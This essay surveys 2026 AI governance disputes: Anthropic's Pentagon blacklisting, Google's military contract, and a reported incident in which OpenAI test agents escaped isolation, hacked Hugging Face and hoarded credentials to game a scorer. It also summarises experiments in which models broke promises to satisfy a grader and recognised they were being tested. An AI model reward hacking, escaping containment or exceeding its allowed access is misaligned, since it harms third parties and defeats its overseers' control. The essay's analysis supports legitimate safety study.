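American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the terms. They were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

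These two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a copy of the model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. (An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person.) On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

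Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that he could not "in good conscience" agree.

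The government had a serious argument, because unlike a software company, elected leaders answer to voters for how an army fights. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone the company for permission when it needed an exception, which would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack. But a supplier that declines to sell something has no veto if the customer can buy it elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline.

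### The blacklisting and the two court rulings

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies like the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

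| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruling** | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Security risk** | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" for finding a risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin doubted that this distrust was genuine. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

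In Washington, the majority gave more weight to Claude's behaviour. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also thought it was up to the president and the defence secretary to balance such risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with her colleagues over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

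Despite the first ruling, the second leaves Anthropic shut out of military work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

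Neither court had to decide whether Claude should choose targets. Lin said that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed.

### Google's contract and Turner's departure

In early 2026, Alex Turner, the safety researcher who had thought an AI takeover was possible only if a human asked for it, was working at Google DeepMind. He was trying to stop his employer from accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract language and a review body. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sent the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never told him what they thought of it.

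In April Google signed the contract anyway. It lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner resigned. He considers the "should not" clause unenforceable, and the rest of the wording supports that view.

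His sharpest complaint is about a 2018 pledge in which Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind itself promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In a shorter statement, also titled *Why I left Google DeepMind* and published as turntrout, he accuses Hassabis of claiming that the company's principles had not changed, even though Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the ban on weapons. Dean left Google later in 2026 to found a company, though there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract.

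Turner was a participant, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. But most of his case rests on the pledge and the contract's wording, which are public. His proposal allowed military use for missile defence, logistics and research, and required appropriate human control over each attack.

### The case for neutrality

"All lawful uses" is a natural demand from someone who accepts the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that technologies are good or bad only in how they are used. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave one of the best defences of this thesis in a 2014 essay whose title borrows the slogan that guns don't kill people. He argues that values belong to people, because people have aims and make choices. An engineer can measure a bridge's height and weight but will never find a value in it. The designer's intentions are facts about the designer,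 and later users can ignore them.

The defence also has a moral point, because if people blame the machine, the person who gave the order may escape blame. It fits Claude better than it fits most objects, since the same model can summarise medical research or plan a cyberattack.

A defender of neutrality can admit that design makes some uses easier than others. A landmine, for example, is better suited to injuring people than to anything else. But then the designer's choice is open to moral criticism before anyone has used the product, and the fact that metal is morally neutral doesn't help an engineer decide whether to build landmines.

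### Winner's two arguments

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technologies can be political in two ways. One is that a technology's design can settle a dispute between groups of people. For example, in the 1880s the owner of a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines was fighting his skilled workers' union. He installed new moulding equipment that produced worse castings at a higher cost than those workers had, and abandoned it after three years, by which time the union was gone.

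Winner's most famous example has held up less well. He wrote that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, built low bridges over the parkways to Long Island to keep buses from bringing poor and Black people to the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that buses were already banned from those parkways, so the height of the bridges made little difference.

Winner's best example is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was expensive and suited large farms, and between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Pitt's defence works for Moses, whose prejudices were his own, but it works much less well for the harvester. Nobody set out to ruin small growers, and the farmers who bought the machine used it to pick tomatoes, so the harm can't be blamed on misuse.

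Winner also argues that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, certain forms of authority. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, even in a democracy, because the alternative is too dangerous. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons fit the weaker version of this claim, because a government that has them needs fewer willing informers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of leverage. A democracy could own such machines without becoming a tyranny, but it would lose one of its protections. Amodei made a similar point in his January 2026 essay when he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

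Claude also illustrates the argument about design. Anthropic's contract did not settle the dispute over weapons, because the Pentagon could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing. Training the model to refuse would have come closer to settling it. Claude had already refused some government requests in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon wanted a neutral tool, and in the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases".

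That fear was reasonable, because a language model's behaviour comes from training, and someone has to decide what behaviour to train. Even a model that helps with every lawful request has a disposition to defer to the law as the current government interprets it.

### The values in machine-learning papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for values in the research that models come from. They read 100 highly cited papers line by line, marking what each one presented as a merit, and found 59 values. The papers came from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and were published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. The most common values were performance, the ability to generalise to new cases, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society,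 and 1% discussed possible harm. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines these values in ways that tend to centralise power. For instance, defining performance as beating a rival's score on a huge dataset favours whoever can afford the dataset and the computers.

The counts are more convincing than the conclusion drawn from them. A paper on a faster algorithm may omit its social effects because its readers expect an algorithm. The sample consists of highly cited papers, which are not typical, and it ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Someone who believes technology is neutral could also accept every figure, since the figures describe the values of researchers, not of the programs they wrote.

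However, the study shows that researchers choose what to improve long before a customer chooses a use. For example, researchers prize generality, the ability to handle tasks nobody planned for, which also lets an army apply a model built for office work to military intelligence.

### Harm that no user chose

A trained model can do harm even when no user chose it. Safety researchers can still sound as if they believe technology is neutral, because under the orthogonality thesis, capability is separable from goals and is neither good nor bad by itself.

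In an invented example, a system watches an area containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It marks 99 military vehicles as targets, but also 99 civilian ones, because 1% of 9,900 is 99. If it fires by itself, half of its targets are civilian, although the commander ordered attacks only on military vehicles. A person who caught nine out of ten of these mistakes before the system fired would reduce the number of civilian targets to about 10.

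Careful testing would reveal this kind of ordinary error, but misalignment is harder to find. Suppose the developers trained the system on past strikes, nearly all of them on convoys moving at night, and it learned to look for convoys at night. It would do well in tests based on the same records. But in a war where aid agencies also travelled after dark, it would attack them even though no user had chosen to.

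Someone who thinks technology is neutral can reply that deploying an unreliable weapon is a reckless use of it. That is often right, but it is fair to blame a commander only if they could have discovered the fault, and with a large language model even the developer may be unable to find it. Both sides in the San Francisco case accepted that models like Claude can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

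### What would satisfy each objection

The three views lead to different policies. If technology is neutral, a company should sell the tool and prohibit the bad uses, roughly as Anthropic did. Winner's arguments better support the Maven protesters, who wanted Google not to build for war at all. If the worry is what the system might do by itself, nobody should arm it until it is reliable. The table shows how far two changes would meet each objection.

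| Objection | The model becomes reliable | An enforceable law bans the worst uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Some uses are wrong** (neutral view) | Remains | Mostly met |
| **The system favours concentrated power** (Winner) | Remains, and may grow | Partly met, while the law lasts |
| **The system may do what nobody chose** (safety view) | Met | Remains for every permitted use |

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Its case against autonomous weapons was mainly about safety, and Amodei tied it to what "today's technology" can reliably do, so that objection no longer holds if the models get good enough. Its case against mass surveillance was mostly about power, and it gets stronger as the models improve, because a better model would profile a population more thoroughly. (Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a safety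 concern.) A company that defends both limits as matters of reliability should therefore expect to lose one of the arguments fairly soon, and anyone who wants a lasting ban on autonomous weapons needs a reason other than error rates.

### The military work that Anthropic accepts

Some critics think the dispute over two exceptions hides how much Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that *The Intercept* sued to obtain and describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's contract supports this view, since it allowed offensive cyber operations. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, whereas Turner's proposal would have restricted the profiling of people of any nationality.

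A contract that prohibits fully autonomous weapons may also exclude very little if experts can't agree on where full autonomy begins. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians. Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, wasn't sure that the drone counted as fully autonomous, because people had chosen the kind of target and fired it towards a particular petrol station. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then crashes into it, has picked its own targets for decades.

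It does not exclude a model that recommends targets for a person to approve. The American military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war with Iran and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to reject a target. In the vehicle example, someone who approved every target would save no civilians. Gebru's complaint that talk of extinction hides the weapons already in use has some merit here, although the company that objected in this dispute is known for such talk.

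Anthropic has never claimed to oppose military work. Amodei thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and he said in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. On that view, the two limits rule out the few uses that would damage the democracy the army is defending. The position is coherent, but it offers little reassurance to foreigners subjected to the permitted uses.

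The record gives less support to the critics' harsher suggestion that the limits are mostly marketing. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed, as Google did two months later. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, so the refusal may have helped the company in the end, but Amodei could not have known that it would when he let the deadline pass.

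## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Safety and ethics researchers both saw the attack as confirmation of their warnings.

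### The attack and OpenAI's response

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. To see what the agents could do, OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than it gives the models its customers use.

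The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. Many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, to get a passing mark on tasks they could not solve. They believed the scorer would check their method as well as their answer. OpenAI's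 version checked only the answer, which most of them already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents took over dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and then went deeper into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, but in early September it was still checking whether its partners' or customers' data had been exposed.

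Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed something unusual on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed its involvement on July 21. One of its teams had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents were leaving messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not realise what it meant.

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning that its more capable agents write down during training and tests. Staff should stop the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".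 According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta reported a similar case.

The numbers in the independent investigation are approximate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and used AI models to read a huge number of records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that these models repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, and that some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

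### A misaligned system or a negligent company

Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". He added that a human who did the same things would have committed crimes, and that the agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

The records support this reading. Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but attacked it anyway because doing so might improve their score. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. This is reward hacking, like ChatGPT's flattery, but by a much more capable system.

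The agents showed a weak form of instrumental convergence. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. A month before the attack, Thorstad (2026) had argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. The attack does not refute him. The agents sought access for the sake of a test, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, which is odd behaviour for a system that protects its own goal above all. The attack on Hugging Face faded when it produced nothing useful about the scorer and many agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators.

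Timnit Gebru blames the companies. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said technology leaders market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". Two days before the interview, several of them had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

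Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, applied similar reasoning to the attack itself on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2026). Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and has audited nuclear plants, said the company had trained agents to attack systems and to cooperate, put them in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. She said an ordinary security researcher who let a self-spreading program escape from a badly built test would be in a lot of trouble. She also pointed out that people who think the models have dangerous intentions have even less excuse for leaving them unmonitored.

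OpenAI's figures mostly support her. The company already monitored many of its training runs, but not these tests. It says its current monitor, which it improved with hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

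Khlaaf goes too far, however, when she says the agents were just pursuing an objective that OpenAI had trained them to pursue. OpenAI had asked them to break into particular test programs, not into another company. If a firm hires a burglar to test its locks and he robs the house next door while unsupervised, the firm is plainly negligent, but it also needs to know why he did it before it hires anyone else. Similarly, OpenAI's negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked Hugging Face, which their training helps explain.

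A profit motive is harder to see in this attack than in ChatGPT's flattery, because the attack earned OpenAI nothing and delayed its research. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry blames profit-seeking for the power that AI insiders describe as running out of control. The best evidence for his view here is that OpenAI protected the products its customers used more carefully than it protected outsiders from its experiments. Testing what a model can do is a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards, but not to stop monitoring it.

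The attack also bears on how soon the worst harm might come. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers had generally put the chance of AI agents escaping control in this way "near zero". These agents did escape OpenAI's control, though only for days and in a limited sense. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. She also judged it more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a "full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf completely disagreed after hearing that judgement read out on PBS. Cotra's figure is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring "halfway", but "near zero" is no longer a reasonable estimate for escapes like this one.

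### Does a model have goals?

People naturally describe the agents with words like "wanted" and "believed", and some critics think these words cause the confusion. Richard Seymour makes this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He writes that a language model is a fixed function that a computer runs repeatedly, and that it has no inner life and no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may talk about its goals because this helps them predict what it will do, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. But he argues that such a "goal" is only a regularity that observers have noticed and "not a real cause".

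Seymour then turns to Nick Bostrom's argument that a misaligned goal generates further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour thinks the fear of AI takeover depends on shifting from treating goals as descriptions to treating them as causes, because a description can't generate anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests to the science fiction of the 1990s.

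Seymour may well be right that models have no inner life, but his conclusion about causes does not follow. If someone turns a thermostat from 18 degrees to 22, the heating comes on. The setting is a cause in the ordinary sense that changing it changes what happens, even though the thermostat doesn't want anything. A system doesn't need an inner life to generate new goals either. A route planner set for the airport may first direct the driver to a bridge, and then to a tunnel if the bridge is closed. Reaching the bridge was an intermediate goal that the planner calculated.

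In *Domination*, Butterick draws the same distinction from Bostrom's paperclip example, arguing that an AI could do enormous damage while pursuing some other aim, without acquiring "evil sentience". Hugging Face had to do the same cleanup whether or not the agents felt anything.

Seymour also says that a model has no active persistence over time. That is true of the function, but an agent keeps a written record of its work and starts each new step from that record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could also read one another's messages. An aim could therefore last for days in these records and messages while the function stayed the same.

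In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry takes a middle position. He thinks a model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love. But he also thinks a model could learn to imitate self-preservation from human writing, and that its behavior might be indistinguishable from real self-preservation. He therefore supports hard limits on agents that work alone for long periods.

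Boudry disputes that instrumental convergence is inevitable, arguing that programmers should give every objective a condition such as "until further notice". This would be a good solution if programmers could write the objective into a language model, but they train the model on scores and have to hope that it learns the condition too. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents wrote that it was unethical and refused to take part. Another agent had similar doubts but continued when a different agent told it to.

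Seymour's objection is more useful as a warning about blame. Saying "the agents went rogue" makes OpenAI sound like a bystander, and Khlaaf thinks the company finds that framing convenient. But OpenAI would still be responsible if its models did have goals, just as the owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for a bite even though the dog had aims of its own.

### Do models learn to side with their grader?

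As with the thermostat, we can test what a model is pursuing by changing one thing that ought to matter and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in July, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and at OpenAI.

They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what its grader rewards. (The grader is the program that scores its work during training.) Normally the two look the same, because the grader is supposed to reward what the developers intend. So the team made them conflict:

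1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these.
2. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They asked each copy to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and gave it a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool.
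4. They counted how often each copy broke its promise.

The documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, so neither copy could imitate an example of a model lying. The team used an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single training run. Neither version had received safety training.

| Promises broken | Model believes the grader rewards finishing | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
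|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to score well. The same change in belief had a much larger effect after more training, so the training had apparently altered something inside the model that connects the grader's preferences to its actions. This is good evidence against the idea that a model's goal is only an observer's description. Whether to call what changed a goal is partly a matter of taste, but it helps cause the model's behavior.

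The late version had already broken its promise at close to that 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. That could be encouraging, since better grading could produce better behaviour, but only while the model thinks somebody is grading it.

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence, from harmless questions of programming style, that the late version did not simply absorb the documents better. When the documents described a disagreement between the grader and either users or OpenAI's leaders, later versions sided with the grader more. The effect changed much less when the disagreement was between users and the leaders, although better absorption should have increased both effects.

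The team also tried two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. Cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Both results concern how the models build lists in code, which nobody had trained them to cheat on.

These experiments show that training for ability can make a model side with its grader. They don't show how often this happens, because the comparison over time comes from one training run, most of the tasks were short, and safety training might reduce the effect. On December 4, the blogger vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, showed no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues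 had to adjust their method a great deal before it gave reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such tendencies more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

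To see why this is plausible, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only ten times, but working out what the grader wants can still earn one 1,000 times. This is a problem because varied training is the usual remedy for a model that has learned something too narrow, like the imaginary weapon that looked for convoys at night.

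Van der Weij and colleagues have tested the framework on several models and training methods. A lab could use it to find which pressure is spreading a bad trait, which is more useful than discovering the trait after release. But the framework measures how common a trait becomes, so a lab would need other evidence to estimate how much damage the trait would do in the world.

### Paying for harm afterwards

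Gebru proposes enforcing existing law. In a negligence case, the victim sues, and a company that failed to take reasonable care pays for the damage. This can work even if no legislator foresaw the accident. A company that expects to pay also has a reason to take precautions, and it usually knows better than a regulator which ones would work.

Hugging Face would be an unusually good plaintiff because it has lawyers and knows whose agents attacked it. Many people harmed by AI don't know that a system harmed them or how to prove it. Sharma (2025) observes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. Product liability, which Adam Raine's parents are relying on, also fits the attack poorly because OpenAI never sold the research model to anyone.

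Criminal law has a different gap. American computer crime law generally punishes people who intend to break in, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to. If Seymour is right, the agents had no intentions either. Slabe therefore proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm that AI agents cause. So existing law may not be quite as sufficient as Gebru suggests, though California's suit over the attack will show how far that law reaches.

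Liability is weakest when the harm is enormous. No one could sue after an accident that killed everyone, and after a smaller one, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society but only $8 billion to the owners of a company worth $800 billion, so they will skip it.

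Bengio wants to require liability insurance, which would help with the middle of this range. An insurer would inspect the precautions and charge more for dangerous work before anything went wrong. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and none could compensate people for an irreversible catastrophe.

Not all ethics researchers think lawsuits are enough. In August, Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims that it had designed addictive products for children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said that society could not rely on fines or litigation after the harm was done, and called for "rules of the road".

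### Requiring approval first

Under an approval system, a developer has to show that its model is safe before releasing it, so a model whose safety is unknown isn't released. That makes approval much better suited to irreversible harm than liability, which applies only after someone has been harmed.

A rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. Bengio's proposal would also cover training, since he wants independent experts to be convinced that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". A regulator would then have to examine experiments inside the company, which would require more access to its secrets and much more expertise.

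It also gives the company more reasons and more chances to influence the regulator. The regulator would need the company's data to understand the model, and the regulator's staff might hope to work for the company later. Large companies might even welcome strict rules if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Gebru fears this kind of capture, and Sharma also warns that a government can fall for "industry's siren song".

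Khlaaf wants audits to be compulsory and auditors to be independent. In her view, a company should not choose its auditor or decide what the auditor sees, and the two should not share funders. She criticised the METR investigation because OpenAI controlled what data it provided. It shared agents' messages and written reasoning but, she said, not the system logs. The investigation still produced a damaging account of OpenAI's agents, so voluntary access has some value, but Wijk and colleagues could not have forced OpenAI to provide fuller data.

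Sharma suggests licensing the engineers instead, as governments do with doctors, so that the profession sets standards and disciplines its own members. An engineer could then refuse an unsafe instruction on professional grounds. But if most of the profession works for a few rich companies, those companies could capture it too.

Even an honest regulator could be misled, because its safety test is another grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could pass safety tests by giving whatever answers the grader would score highly. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised that it was probably in a test and chose the answer that would look good. A court avoids this problem because it judges what a model did, but it can do so only after the harm has happened.

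The two remedies fail in different cases, which is a good reason to have both. They conflict only if approval protects a company from being sued. The US Supreme Court has ruled differently on this for different medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims about the device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label, even though the same federal agency had approved the label. Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by stating in an AI law that approval is not a defence.

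### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

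This puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Bengio wants. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that burden would be to meet. In early July, OpenAI's security staff did not understand what the company's agents had been doing, so a government lawyer could hardly have proved to a judge that disaster was imminent. Evaluators without licences might also compete to please the companies that hire them, which is Khlaaf's objection to voluntary audits.

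There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since the Pentagon's blacklisting gave Anthropic good reason not to want officials to be able to block its products at will. But the draft protects companies from abuse of that power by making the regulator prove an imminent catastrophe first, which leaves the power nearly useless. A judge could review the regulator's decisions without that requirement.

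The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The scope of the override matters a great deal to the ethics tradition, because much of the existing law that Gebru wants to enforce is state law, including the law behind the Raines' case. A federal bill with weak approval and broad limits on state law could leave the public with less protection of either kind. The episode also gives some support to Gebru's argument about capture, because a frontier lab had privately drafted the rules for its own industry, and outsiders could criticise them only because somebody leaked the text.

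### Laws that both groups supported

Ethics and safety organisations have often wanted the same legislation. In 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute, DAIR, urged the European Union not to exempt general-purpose models from its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for this too. The final Act covers these models and places extra duties on the most powerful ones.

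In 2025, organisations from both traditions opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who disclose dangers. Its sponsors included Encode, which had worked with the Future of Life Institute, and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous incident, but it doesn't require the company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

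## The 2026 resignations and the argument over working inside the labs

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, and ten days later the post had more than 170 million views, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

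### Coxon, and the colleagues who agreed but stayed

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then, for part of 2026, at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he accuses both companies of racing towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Anthropic's founders had justified building frontier models in much the same way. Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble".

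He urged other lab researchers to call for different conditions, which they could do without quitting. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made them more likely. But he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Slashdot, his disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was over whether China and the United States could ever negotiate a way out of the race.

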